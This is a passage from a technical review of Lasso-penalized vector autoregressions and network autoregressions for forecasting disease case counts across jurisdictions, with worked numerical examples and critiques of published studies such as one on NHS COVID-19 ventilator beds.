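In the last row, moving the coefficient from 0 to −0.01 improves the fit by about 0.001. The Lasso penalty for this step is 0.002, so the Lasso leaves the coefficient at 0. The ridge penalty is only 0.00001, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so ridge always keeps a small coefficient. In a VAR with eight jurisdictions and 25 lags, ridge would leave all 200 predictors in every equation.

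The objective differs between papers, which changes the meaning of λ. Craddock and colleagues leave out the factor ½ and sum the squared errors without dividing by the number of rows. Without the ½, minimizing $(b-z)^2 + \lambda|b|$ gives a threshold of λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimates in the table would become 0.50, 0.15 and 0. Without the division, the same λ has less effect as the series grows. A value of λ from one paper is therefore of little use in another without the formula for the objective.

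### Coordinate descent

Past counts from different jurisdictions are usually correlated, and then soft thresholding the least squares estimates no longer gives the right answer. Software usually finds the coefficients by coordinate descent, which updates one at a time:

1. Set every coefficient to zero.
2. For the first predictor, calculate the part of the outcome that the other predictors' current coefficients leave unexplained.
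3. Regress this remainder on the predictor by least squares, and apply soft thresholding to the result.
4. Do the same for each of the other predictors, then start again with the first. Stop when a full round changes almost nothing.

Suppose a forecaster predicts county B's count from last week's counts in a city and its suburb. In this invented example, all counts are standardized. B's count has a correlation of 0.8 with the city's and 0.5 with the suburb's, and the city's and suburb's counts have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. With λ = 0.2, the suburb's first coefficient is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30. This accounts for 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 of the city's 0.8 correlation with B, which leaves 0.62. Subtracting λ again gives the city a first coefficient of 0.62 − 0.2 = 0.42.

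| Round | Suburb | City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 |

By the third round, the city explains so much that only 0.16 remains for the suburb. This is below the threshold, so the Lasso sets the suburb's coefficient to zero. Least squares would have kept both, with coefficients of 0.03 for the suburb and 0.78 for the city.

A coefficient can fall to zero in one round and become nonzero again in the next, unlike in a stepwise search. *VARX-L* cites a proof that the procedure converges to the overall minimum, so the order of the predictors mainly affects how many rounds it takes.

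### Separate equations for each jurisdiction

With λ fixed, a forecaster can minimize the VAR's total squared error plus penalty by running coordinate descent for each jurisdiction separately. This works because both the squared error and the penalty are sums over jurisdictions, and no coefficient appears in two equations.

Fitting a separate Lasso for each jurisdiction ignores the correlation between the jurisdictions' errors. This loses some information, because accounting for the correlation would change the Lasso coefficients, although it would not change the coefficients in a least squares VAR.

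Ignoring correlation between the errors may reduce forecast accuracy only slightly. *VARX-L* includes a simulation with correlated errors, where five series were forecast from their own past and that of five others, using 100 time points. Although the Lasso did not account for the correlation, its squared forecast error was 44% lower than that of least squares with lags chosen by AIC, and 27% lower than with lags chosen by BIC. About 90% of the true coefficients were zero, which favours the Lasso.

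### Constants and scaling

The penalty normally excludes the constants, because shrinking them would pull every forecast toward zero cases. Software can leave them unpenalized by subtracting each column's average, fitting the coefficients, and calculating the constant from the averages. The formula Craddock and colleagues print does penalize the constants. This should have little effect on their forecasts, because they differenced the data first, and the constant in a model of weekly changes is close to zero.

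The Lasso shrinks a coefficient more when its predictor varies less. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the coefficient of a predictor with variance $s^2$ moves toward zero by $\lambda/s^2$, stopping if it reaches zero. Suppose weekly counts have a variance of 100 in a large county and 1 in a small one, and each county's own lag has a least squares coefficient of 0.15. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the large county's coefficient falls to 0.148 and the small county's falls to zero. The two series are equally persistent, but the Lasso discards the small county's lag because its counts vary less.

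The usual solution is to standardize each series before fitting, as *VARX-L* does. To convert a coefficient back into cases, the forecaster multiplies it by the standard deviation of the predicted series and divides by that of the predictor. In a rolling evaluation, the averages and standard deviations must come only from the weeks available at the time, or the forecast will use information about later outbreaks.

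Craddock and colleagues list no standardization step. Unless their software standardized the data automatically, the penalty was heavier for San Diego County than for New York City, which had more than three times as many cases in 2023.

Standardizing can also cause problems. If a county reports one case in each of two weeks and none in the other fifty, a single case is about five standard deviations above the county's average and counts as much as a major outbreak elsewhere. In *Data-Driven Tuning Parameter Selection for High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, Kock, Pedersen and Sørensen (2024) also object on theoretical grounds that rescaling can change how the values of a time series depend on one another. They do not rescale the data and instead give each predictor its own penalty weight.

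### Choosing λ on later weeks

Forecasters usually compare values of λ by their errors on weeks not yet used to fit the model, because the fit to the weeks already used is always closest when λ is zero.

*VARX-L* describes such a procedure, which starts from the smallest λ that sets every coefficient to zero. In the example of the city and the suburb, this is 0.8, the larger of the two correlations with B. Ten values are usually enough, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from the first value down to 1/25 of it, which is 0.032 here. For each value, the forecaster fits the model to the first third of the data and then runs a rolling evaluation through the second third. The forecaster then chooses the λ with the smallest average squared error and uses the last third to test the forecasts.

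Moving forward in blocks takes less computation. With 100 weeks split into ten blocks, the forecaster fits the model to the first five blocks and tests it on the sixth, then fits it to the first six and tests it on the seventh, and so on. This requires five fits for each λ instead of one for every week.

Ordinary cross-validation assigns rows to groups at random and predicts each group from all the others. With time series, this can make the model look more accurate than it will be, and can lead to a λ that is too small. In the table of counties A and B, B's count of 3 in week 3 is the outcome in the first row and a predictor in the other two, so holding out the first row doesn't remove that count from the data used for fitting. When a week in the middle of an outbreak is held out, the model can also be fitted to weeks on both sides of it from the same outbreak, whereas a real forecast can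 use only the earlier ones. Smoothing makes this worse, because neighbouring averages share most of their raw counts.

Keeping the data in time order leaves few forecasts for choosing λ when the series is short. After differencing, one year of weekly counts with 25 lags gives only 26 rows. The first fit uses some of these, so fewer than 26 forecasts per jurisdiction remain. If counts are low and steady in those weeks, the chosen λ may remove predictors that would matter in an outbreak.

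If the forecaster uses a single λ for all jurisdictions, they can pool the errors from every series to choose it. A separate λ for each equation allows for some series being noisier than others, but the forecaster must then choose each λ using the errors from only one jurisdiction.

### Calculating λ from the noise

Two recent methods calculate λ without holding out any weeks of data. Both estimate how large a coefficient could get by chance and set the threshold accordingly.

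Kock and colleagues start from the fact that even a useless predictor will be slightly correlated with the errors in a finite series. For a standardized predictor, the typical size of this chance correlation is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, σ, and shrinks with $\sqrt{T}$. In the uncorrelated case, their threshold for predictor $j$ works out as

$$\frac{1.1\,q}{\sqrt{T}}\,v_j$$

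Here $v_j$ is the root mean square of the product of the predictor and the error, and it is about σ if the two are independent. The number $q$ comes from the normal distribution and increases with the number of coefficients in the VAR, because with more useless predictors, it is more likely that one will look useful by chance. With eight jurisdictions, four lags and 100 rows, $q$ is about 3.9 and the threshold is about 0.43σ. The chance that noise alone would push at least one of the 256 coefficients over this threshold is about 0.4%.

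The true errors are unknown, so the method estimates them in rounds. It first uses the outcome in place of the errors, fits the Lasso, recalculates each $v_j$ from the residuals, and fits again. Kock and colleagues used 15 rounds but found that five are usually enough. They proved that the resulting coefficients approach the true ones in long, stationary series with few nonzero coefficients. They describe this as the first such guarantee for a data-driven λ with dependent data.

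They then forecast 127 monthly US economic series over ten years. With one lag, least squares had an average squared error 40% higher than their Lasso's. With more lags, they repeatedly could not compute least squares. They did not compare their λ with one from cross-validation, so the results support the Lasso more than their way of choosing λ.

With 26 rows, eight jurisdictions and 25 lags, the threshold rises to about $0.94v_j$. For roughly normal data, this would remove practically every predictor, however strong its correlation with the outcome. Such strictness is reasonable for a search of 200 predictors with one year of data, but it would leave a health department with no cross lags.

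*Autotune* (Sadhukhan, Wilms and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason for such strictness. Because the Lasso shrinks useful coefficients, its residuals are larger than the true errors. The noise estimate is then too high, which raises λ and shrinks the coefficients further. Suppose the city and the suburb from the earlier example belong to a system with eight jurisdictions, four lags and 100 rows, and the city is the only useful predictor. If the noise were estimated from the true errors, the city's threshold would be about 0.26, but with normally distributed data, repeated fitting raises it to about 0.39. The city's coefficient would then be 0.41, about half its least squares value.

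Their own method, Autotune, estimates the noise from a small least squares regression, which has no shrinkage:

1. Set λ to half the value that would remove every predictor, and run one round of coordinate descent.
2. Rank the predictors, which amounts to ordering them by the size of their coefficients.
3. Add them to a least squares regression one at a time, until a statistical test finds no clear improvement.
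4. Multiply the starting λ by the share of the outcome's variance that this regression leaves unexplained.
5. Repeat with the new λ until the set of predictors stops growing or changing, then finish the Lasso fit.

In the example, the starting λ is 0.4. The city alone explains 64% of the variance in B's count, so the new λ is 0.4 × 0.36, or about 0.14, and the city's coefficient is about 0.66.

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Autotune on simulated VARs with up to 30 series and 100 or 200 observations. It ran 60 to 175 times faster than cross-validation in time order. Its coefficients were about as accurate as those from cross-validation when there were few series and more accurate when there were many, and it identified the true predictors better in all but the easiest cases. They did not test forecasts from these VARs. Every simulated system had a single lag and independent errors. They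 report that Autotune depends somewhat on its starting value and becomes less accurate when the signal is very strong.

Speed matters little with eight jurisdictions. Being able to use every week of data to estimate the coefficients is more useful for disease forecasting, but whether this improves forecasts of real case counts is still unknown.

### Large effects shrink too

The Lasso subtracts the same amount from a large, well-supported coefficient as from a small, doubtful one. Suppose a county's own lag has a true coefficient of 0.9 and the Lasso reduces it to 0.7. If this week's count is ten cases above average, the forecasts for the next two weeks should be 9 and 8.1 cases above average, but with the shrunken coefficient they are 7 and 4.9. The forecasts are therefore too low during an outbreak, and the error grows from 2 cases in the first week to 3.2 in the second.

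A smaller λ would reduce this bias but let in more useless predictors. Since λ controls both, there may be no value that does well on both. In practice, the Lasso tends to keep many predictors that don't belong, according to Sadhukhan and colleagues.

Shrinking a coefficient can improve the forecast even if the predictor is real, because a coefficient estimated from a year of noisy counts is often too large by chance.

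### More predictors than rows

The Lasso still works when an equation has more predictors than rows, but it then generally keeps no more predictors than rows. In the example with two counties and a single row of data, County B's equation was $10a + 2b = 5$, where $a$ is the coefficient on A's past count and $b$ the coefficient on B's own. The true values, $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, satisfy it and sum to 0.9. Reducing $b$ by 0.5 and raising $a$ by 0.1 leaves the fit unchanged but lowers the sum to 0.5. With a very small λ, the Lasso therefore gives $a$ close to 0.5 and $b$ equal to zero, so it keeps one predictor for one row.

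The same exchange is possible whenever there are more nonzero coefficients than rows. The forecaster can adjust the coefficients together, without changing the fit or increasing the penalty, until one of them reaches zero. In an equation with 26 rows and 200 predictors, the Lasso would therefore keep at most 26 predictors, even if 50 were useful.

The Lasso gives a single solution where least squares could not, but in this case the solution is wrong. It forecasts about 2.5 cases for B, while the true coefficients give 4.5. The Lasso dropped B's own lag because A's past count was larger, and a larger count needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same fit. If the forecaster rescaled the two past counts to be equal, the penalty would not favour either, and there would again be infinitely many solutions. When predictors are strongly correlated, small changes in the data can also change which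 ones the Lasso keeps.

### Refitting by least squares

One remedy for shrinkage is to use the Lasso only to select predictors, then re-estimate their coefficients by least squares. In the example of the city and the suburb, the Lasso with λ = 0.2 kept only the city, with a coefficient of 0.60. Refitting restores it to 0.8.

How well refitting works depends on which predictors the Lasso selects. Kock and colleagues compared refitting with the plain Lasso in simulated VARs with 16 to 128 series. When each series depended only on its own last value and the errors were independent, the Lasso usually selected the right predictor, and refitting gave much more accurate coefficients. When the errors of different series had a correlation of 0.9, the Lasso often failed to distinguish the right predictor from similar ones, and refitting did worse than leaving the coefficients shrunken. Shrinkage limits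 the harm from a wrong predictor by keeping its coefficient small, and refitting by least squares removes that shrinkage.

Disease counts can resemble the second case, because holidays, national outbreaks and changes in testing affect many jurisdictions at once. Refitting is also risky when the Lasso has kept almost as many predictors as there are rows, since least squares then fits the noise almost perfectly. A forecaster who plans to refit should choose λ by the errors of the refitted forecasts. The best λ will often be larger than for the plain Lasso, because refitting undoes the shrinkage of the coefficients that remain.

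### The adaptive Lasso

The adaptive Lasso, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, reduces the penalty on coefficients that look large in a preliminary fit. In its simplest form, the penalty on each coefficient is λ divided by the absolute value of its preliminary estimate. For uncorrelated predictors with least squares estimates of 0.60, 0.25 and −0.10, setting λ to 0.05 gives the following thresholds:

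| Least squares | Threshold | Adaptive Lasso | Lasso with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions keep the same two predictors, but the largest coefficient loses 0.08 instead of 0.20.

Ren and Zhang (2010) showed in *Subset selection for vector autoregressive processes via adaptive Lasso* that, with suitable tuning, the adaptive Lasso identifies the correct predictors in a VAR with a probability that approaches 1 as the series grows longer. But in their simulations of short series, a hybrid procedure gave the best results.

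When an equation has more coefficients than rows, least squares cannot provide the adaptive Lasso's preliminary estimates, so forecasters use ridge or a first Lasso instead. If a first Lasso sets a coefficient to zero, dividing by that estimate makes the coefficient's penalty infinite, so the adaptive Lasso also excludes the predictor. It can still correct the shrinkage of the remaining coefficients and remove more predictors.

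The preliminary estimates come from the same short series as the final ones, so a coefficient that is large by chance gets a light penalty. Grouped and lag-ordered penalties use prior knowledge instead, for example that last week's count is usually a better predictor than one from five months ago.

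## Penalties and restrictions that use lag order and geography

With the plain Lasso, a coefficient of 0.1 on a county's own count last week adds as much to the penalty as a coefficient of 0.1 on a distant state's count 25 weeks ago, although the first is far more plausible. A forecaster can change the penalty so that implausible coefficients are harder to include, or decide before fitting, usually from a map, which jurisdictions may influence each other.

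The penalties in this section replace the Lasso's sum of absolute coefficients but keep the squared errors and λ. Let $b_{ij}^{(\ell)}$ be the coefficient in jurisdiction $i$'s equation on jurisdiction $j$'s count $\ell$ weeks earlier. The length of a list of coefficients, written $\|\cdot\|$, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

### Grouping coefficients by lag

The group Lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced for ordinary regression in 2006, keeps or drops whole groups of coefficients. *VARX-L* applies it to VARs by putting all $K^2$ coefficients at the same lag in one group:

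$$K\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\|\Phi_\ell\|$$

If the predictors are uncorrelated and standardized, this amounts to soft thresholding the length of each group. Suppose a group has two coefficients with least squares estimates of 0.48 and 0.14, so its length is 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 reduces the length to 0.3, which multiplies both estimates by 0.6 and gives 0.29 and 0.08. The plain Lasso with the same threshold would give 0.28 and zero. If the group's length were below 0.2, both coefficients would be zero.

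The penalty includes the factor $K$, the square root of the group's size, because the length of a group of pure noise grows with that square root, and large groups would otherwise be too easy to include. With eight jurisdictions, the threshold for a group is 8λ. If all 64 estimates at a lag are equal, each needs only to exceed λ, but if 63 are zero, the remaining one must exceed 8λ. Grouping by lag therefore works well when a lag matters a little for every pair of places, and badly when it matters for only one pair.

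*VARX-L* recommends this penalty for closely related series, such as unemployment rates by state. Case counts by state seem to fit that description, but keeping one lag for 52 jurisdictions means keeping 2,652 cross lags, many of them for pairs of places with little travel between them.

The sparse group Lasso allows zeros within a group by mixing the two penalties:

$$(1-\alpha)K\sum_{\ell}\|\Phi_\ell\| + \alpha\sum_{i,j,\ell}|b_{ij}^{(\ell)}|$$

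*VARX-L* sets α to $1/(K+1)$, which is about 0.11 for eight jurisdictions. A forecaster can also choose α by rolling evaluation. A value near 0 then suggests that the coefficients at each lag are useful or not as a group, and a value near 1 suggests that the useful coefficients are scattered.

### Separating own lags from cross lags

A county's own past is usually its best single predictor. The own/other penalty in *VARX-L* therefore splits each lag into a group of $K$ own lags and a group of $K(K-1)$ cross lags:

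$$\sqrt{K}\sum_{\ell}\|\Phi_\ell^{\text{own}}\| + \sqrt{K(K-1)}\sum_{\ell}\|\Phi_\ell^{\text{cross}}\|$$

The model can then keep four weeks of a jurisdiction's own lags but only one week of lags from other jurisdictions. Forecasters have also used this penalty to forecast influenza in real time.

In 1979, before the Lasso was introduced, the economist Robert Litterman proposed shrinking cross lags more than own lags, and distant lags more than recent ones. His method, known as the Minnesota prior, works like ridge regression. In *Large Vector Auto Regressions*, Song and Bickel (2011) combined a group penalty on cross lags with a Lasso penalty on own lags. They use the same relative weight between the two penalties for every series, which they concede is hardly realistic. A large city's count may depend almost entirely on its own past while a nearby small county's depends mostly on the city,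 so no single weight would suit both.

### Penalties that rise with the lag

The simplest way to favour recent weeks is to multiply each coefficient's Lasso penalty by a power of its lag:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\ell^{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}|b_{ij}^{(\ell)}|$$

With γ = 0, this is the plain Lasso. With γ = 0.5, the penalty is twice as heavy at lag 4 as at lag 1, and five times as heavy at lag 25. With γ = 1, the penalty is 25 times as heavy at lag 25 as at lag 1.

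The forecaster has to choose γ as well as λ, and there is no epidemiological reason for the penalty to follow a power of the lag. Nicholson and colleagues note that the estimates are sensitive to the choice of weights. In one of their simulations, searching over both took 174 seconds, compared with 9 for the plain Lasso, although the difference would hardly matter with eight jurisdictions.

### Hierarchical penalties

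Nicholson and colleagues proposed penalties that admit a lag only if all shorter lags are also in the model. The most flexible version, which they call elementwise, treats each pair of jurisdictions separately:

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\big\|\big(b_{ij}^{(\ell)},\dots,b_{ij}^{(p)}\big)\big\|$$

For one pair and three lags, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2+b_3^2}+\sqrt{b_2^2+b_3^2}+|b_3|$$

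The coefficient at lag 3 appears in all three terms, while the coefficient at lag 1 appears only in the first. If $b_3$ is not zero, moving $b_1$ slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty, for the same reason that ridge regression keeps small coefficients. The shorter lags therefore enter the model along with the longer one.

With uncorrelated predictors, the estimates can be worked out by soft thresholding the length of each group in turn, starting with the smallest. For λ = 0.1, this gives:

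| Least squares at lags 1, 2, 3 | Lasso | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.17, 0.06 |
| 0, 0, 0.20 | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0.40 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.20 |

The penalty keeps an estimate of 0.20 at lag 3 in the first row, where the estimates at shorter lags are also large, but sets it to zero in the second, where it is the only large estimate. In the third row, the isolated effect is large enough to be kept, but the penalty shrinks it by more than half and also keeps two coefficients that the Lasso would drop.

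The other two versions tie jurisdictions together. The componentwise penalty sets one maximum lag for each equation and applies it to every jurisdiction in that equation:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\big\|b_i^{(\ell:p)}\big\|$$

Here $b_i^{(\ell:p)}$ contains all of equation $i$'s coefficients from lag $\ell$ to lag $p$. The hierarchical own-other penalty adds a second term for each lag, identical except that it leaves out the own coefficient at lag $\ell$:

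$$\sum_{i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\Big(\big\|b_i^{(\ell:p)}\big\|+\big\|\big(b_{i,\text{cross}}^{(\ell)},\,b_i^{(\ell+1:p)}\big)\big\|\Big)$$

Own lags can then run one week further back than cross lags.

### One equation under each penalty

Suppose county B's count depends on its own counts one and two weeks earlier and on county A's count three weeks earlier, but not on county C's. With four lags, B's equation has 12 coefficients, three of them useful. For each penalty, the table lists the smallest set of predictors that can be selected while including the three useful ones.

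| Penalty | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, sparse group or rising with lag | B | B | A | – | 3 |
| Own/other groups | B | B | A, C | – | 4 |
| Hierarchical, elementwise | A, B | A, B | A | – | 5 |
| Group by lag | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | – | 9 |
| Hierarchical, componentwise or own-other | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | – | 9 |

The differences are much larger for long lags. Suppose the model has eight jurisdictions and 25 lags, and A's count matters only at lag 23. The Lasso can include this effect with one coefficient, but no hierarchical penalty can include lag 23 without the shorter lags. The elementwise penalty needs 23 coefficients, one for each week up to that lag, and the componentwise penalty needs 184, because it includes all eight jurisdictions at each of those lags. If A's other estimates are all zero and the predictors are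 uncorrelated, the elementwise penalty subtracts λ from the lag-23 estimate 23 times. The estimate must therefore exceed 23λ to remain nonzero, the same threshold as under a penalty that rises in proportion to the lag.

This restriction is mostly sensible for a disease that passes from person to person in about a week. Infections from 23 weeks ago can affect this week's cases only through the infections in between, which the counts for those weeks should partly reflect. The restriction is a disadvantage for seasonal diseases, for which the count from the same week last year may be useful even if the count from 30 weeks ago is not.

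### Do these penalties forecast better?

Nicholson and colleagues compared the penalties on 45 simulated series with 100 observations each. Within each equation, about 90% of the series had an effect at lag 1 only, and the rest had effects up to lag 4. The table gives the average squared error for models with up to four lags and models with up to twelve.

| Penalty | 4 lags | 12 lags | Increase |
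|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.0228 | 0.0286 | 25% |
| Rising with lag | 0.0227 | 0.0253 | 11% |
| Hierarchical, elementwise | 0.0223 | 0.0236 | 6% |

The choice of penalty hardly mattered when the forecaster knew the right maximum lag. The hierarchical penalty helped by reducing the accuracy lost when the model allowed too many lags. In another simulation, with up to 50 lags, the Lasso's forecasts became substantially worse as the maximum rose, while those from hierarchical penalties changed little. This is a reason to be wary of a plain Lasso with 25 lags, like the one Craddock and colleagues used for mpox. But short lags mattered most in all these simulations, so they don't show how much accuracy a hierarchical penalty loses when only a long lag matters.

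The gains were smaller on real data. For 40 quarterly US economic series with up to four lags, the squared error of forecasts one quarter ahead was 0.494 with the hierarchical own-other penalty, 0.507 with the penalty that rises with lag and 0.510 with the Lasso. Forecasting each series by its average gave 0.653, so most of the improvement came from using a penalized VAR rather than from the choice of penalty.

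*VARX-L* suggests fitting several penalties and keeping the one that forecasts later data best. This is reasonable with decades of data, but with one year of weekly counts, the penalty chosen from five may just be the one that suited a handful of weeks.

### Giving all neighbours the same coefficient

Every penalty so far begins with $K^2p$ possible coefficients. A network autoregression begins with a map instead. The forecaster decides which jurisdictions are neighbours, and the model uses their average:

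$$y_{i,t} = \phi\,y_{i,t-1} + \beta\sum_{j\in N(i)} w_{ij}\,y_{j,t-1} + e_{i,t}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of jurisdiction $i$'s neighbours, and the weights $w_{ij}$ sum to 1. Without other information, each neighbour gets the same weight. Suppose that φ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, and that county B is 2 cases above its average while its neighbours A and C are 10 and 4 cases above theirs. The forecast for B is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 7 = 3.8$ cases above its average.

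This is a VAR in which each jurisdiction's own lag has the coefficient φ, each neighbour's lag has $\beta w_{ij}$, and all other coefficients are zero. It has two coefficients whether there are eight jurisdictions or 140. A second lag adds two more, and including neighbours of neighbours adds one per lag. Since all jurisdictions share the coefficients, least squares can pool their data. Eight jurisdictions with 51 usable weeks provide 408 rows for two coefficients, although rows from the same week are not independent. If a neighbour fails to report, the forecaster can divide its weight among the others.

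However, the model makes the strong assumption that all jurisdictions are equally persistent and respond equally to their neighbours' average. If neighbours are weighted equally, a large city also gets no more weight than a rural county next to it. Models for small counts use similar spatial weights.

### Ventilator beds in 140 NHS trusts

Nason, Salnikov and Cortina-Borja (2023), in *New tools for network time series with an application to COVID-19 hospitalisations*, compared such a model with several VARs. Their data covered COVID-19 patients in 140 NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals, over 452 days from April 2020 to July 2021. They modelled log(1 + count) to bring the data closer to a normal distribution.

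The 2023 version describes the counts as patients transferred to mechanical ventilation beds, while Nason, Salnikov and Cortina-Borja's revised version (2025) describes them as patients occupying those beds. The difference matters for forecasting because many of today's patients will still be in the same beds tomorrow.

Each model had one lag and forecast one day ahead for each of the last ten days. Only the revised version includes the naive forecast, which repeats the previous day's value, and the network model fitted after subtracting each trust's average.

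| Model | Average number of coefficients | Mean squared error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, averages subtracted | 2 | 7.2 | 2.82 |
| Network | 2 | 7.4 | 2.98 |
| Naive forecast | 0 | 7.6 | 3.12 |
| Restricted VAR | 3,773 | 10.6 | 2.48 |
| Sparse VAR | 3,089 | 11.4 | 2.80 |
| Full VAR | 19,600 | 12.3 | 3.18 |
| Separate autoregressions | 140 | 87.4 | 5.15 |

The errors are sums over all 140 trusts. An error of 7.4 is about 0.053 per trust, so a typical forecast of the count plus one was off by a factor of about 1.26.

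The standard deviations describe how much the error varied over the ten days. They are large compared with the gap between the network model and the sparse VAR, partly because some days were harder for every model. In the daily results in the supplement, the network model had a smaller error than both the sparse and full VARs on all ten days. However, these were consecutive days at the end of one series, so they amount to a single short test.

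The network model also had a small advantage from tuning. Nason and colleagues treated trusts as neighbours if they were less than 120 km apart, a distance they chose because it gave the smallest errors. The 2023 version describes these as predictive errors with immediate neighbours, while the revised version refers to the fit of a larger model with 12 lags. They acknowledge using the same data to choose the distance, select the model and assess the forecasts, and say the effect on reliability needs further work. Tuning a single distance is unlikely to explain the gap between 7.4 and 11.4, but it could easily matter for the gap between 7.4 and 7.6.

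### The error of 87.4

The result for separate autoregressions is hard to believe. The naive forecast is a special case of an autoregression, and its error was only 7.6, so an autoregression fitted by least squares to more than 440 days should be about as accurate. The supplement shows the same pattern without explaining it. The separate autoregressions' error was between 78.7 and 96.4 on each of the ten days, while the network model's was between 3.1 and 13.0.

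In the published discussion of *New tools for network time series*, Tunnicliffe Wilson (2026) recalculated the figure and got 7.4, so the original number is almost certainly a computing error.

With this correction, the separate autoregressions are as accurate as the two-coefficient network model. On these ten days, the neighbours' counts added little or nothing to forecasts based on each trust's own past. The estimated coefficients, 0.95 for a trust's own value and 0.043 for its neighbours' average, are consistent with this. If a trust and all its neighbours have 9 ventilated patients each, the forecast for the trust is 8.8. If the neighbours instead have 19 each, the forecast is 9.1.

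Tunnicliffe Wilson still sees value in the network model. Much of the error comes from counts being whole numbers, and no model can remove that part, so even a small reduction may reflect a real improvement in predicting the underlying trend. In the five trusts with the most patients, the slow movements were closely related, so data from other trusts should help predict them.

### Why the sparse VAR did badly

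The supplement also repeats the comparison after differencing the series. The column for the original series uses Tunnicliffe Wilson's figure for the separate autoregressions.

| Model | Original series | Differenced series |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Separate autoregressions | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Sparse VAR | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| Full VAR | 12.3 | 11.4 |

Differencing removes nearly all of the sparse VAR's disadvantage and cuts its number of coefficients from about 3,000 to 451. It probably helps because it changes the forecast that the penalty shrinks toward. In a model of bed numbers, shrinking a trust's own coefficient toward zero pulls the forecast toward the trust's long-run average, which is a poor guide when occupancy barely changes overnight. In a model of daily changes, setting every coefficient to zero gives the naive forecast. The sparse VAR fitted to daily changes did not improve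 on the naive forecast's error of 7.6.

*VARX-L* offers the same benefit without differencing. Its penalty can shrink each series' own lag-1 coefficient toward 1 and all other coefficients toward zero, so a heavy penalty leads to the naive forecast.

The revised version also includes a harder test, with forecasts from day 300, near the start of the second wave's peak. The network model's squared errors one, two and three days ahead were 2.3, 5.1 and 8.0, compared with 6.1, 10.4 and 16.5 for the sparse VAR. These results are more encouraging, but they come from a single starting date, and the comparison omits the naive forecast. Tunnicliffe Wilson found that at an earlier point, when the series he examined was trending, a single-series method that tracks level and trend did better than both the naive forecast and an autoregression, so a network model should have to beat that method too.

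### Other network models

*Network-based time series modeling for COVID-19 incidence in the Republic of Ireland* (Armbruster and Reinert, 2023) applies the same kind of network autoregression to Irish COVID-19 cases.

A forecaster can also combine a network with a sparse set of extra coefficients, estimated from the data, to capture links missing from the network. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Induced Global Matrix Autoregressive Model with Auxiliary Network Data*, did this for output, prices and interest rates in ten developed economies, using trade between countries as the network. Their model had smaller forecast errors than several kinds of VAR, but larger errors than separate autoregressions. They suggest that a version for COVID-19 could use traffic between US states, which may reflect the spread of infection better than distance does. For example, frequent flights can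 closely link two large cities on opposite coasts.

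## When assuming sparsity improves a forecast

VAR-Lasso should forecast better than a dense model, which keeps every predictor, if only a few past counts matter for each jurisdiction, the data can distinguish those few from the rest, and the relations between places persist into the weeks being forecast. Any of these conditions can fail in an epidemic, but when all three hold, the sparse model avoids the noise of estimating coefficients that are really zero.

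### A few large effects or many small ones

Suppose a county's equation has 100 uncorrelated, standardized predictors, and the noise in each least squares estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. In one case, a single predictor has a coefficient of 0.5 and the other 99 have coefficients of zero. In the other case, all 100 have coefficients of 0.05. The predictors together explain the same amount of variance in both cases, since 0.5² and 100 × 0.05² both equal 0.25.

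The table gives the expected sum of squared errors in the coefficients, which equals the variance these errors add to a forecast. For each method, λ is close to its best value.

| True coefficients | Least squares | Lasso, λ = 0.2 | Ridge, λ = 4 | No predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 of 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The Lasso's error is less than a third of ridge's when only one of the 100 predictors matters. When all 100 matter a little, the Lasso does no better than leaving out every predictor, because hardly any estimate exceeds the threshold. Ridge has the same error in both cases because its error depends only on the sum of the squared coefficients, which is the same in both.

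Compared with ridge, a forecast that assumes sparsity gains 0.14 if the assumption holds and loses 0.05 if it doesn't. This tradeoff is different when the predictors are correlated, as disease counts usually are.

### How the error grows with more jurisdictions and lags

Basu and Michailidis (2015), in *Regularized estimation in sparse high-dimensional time series models*, derived an upper limit on the Lasso's error in a VAR. With a suitable λ, the sum of squared errors in the coefficients is very likely to be below a constant times

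$$\left(\frac{Q}{\alpha}\right)^2\frac{s\,\log(K^2p)}{T}$$

Here $s$ is the number of nonzero coefficients across all K equations, $K^2p$ is the number of candidate coefficients, and $T$ is the number of rows. $Q$ reflects how large the chance correlations between past counts and errors can be, and α reflects how distinguishable the predictors are in the data. Both $Q$ and α depend on how strongly the counts are related over time and between places.

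The logarithm comes from the threshold. Among $m$ useless, uncorrelated predictors, the largest estimate that arises by chance is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m/T}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. A threshold at that level removes nearly all the useless predictors, but it also shrinks each useful coefficient by the same amount. The squared error is therefore about $2\sigma^2\log m/T$ for each useful coefficient and close to zero for the others.

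The next table shows how $s\log(K^2p)$ grows relative to its value for eight jurisdictions, four lags and $s = 16$. In the last column, each jurisdiction depends on a quarter of all jurisdictions, at one lag each.

| Jurisdictions, lags | Coefficients | s stays at 16 | Two useful predictors per equation | K/4 useful predictors per equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4 | 256 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
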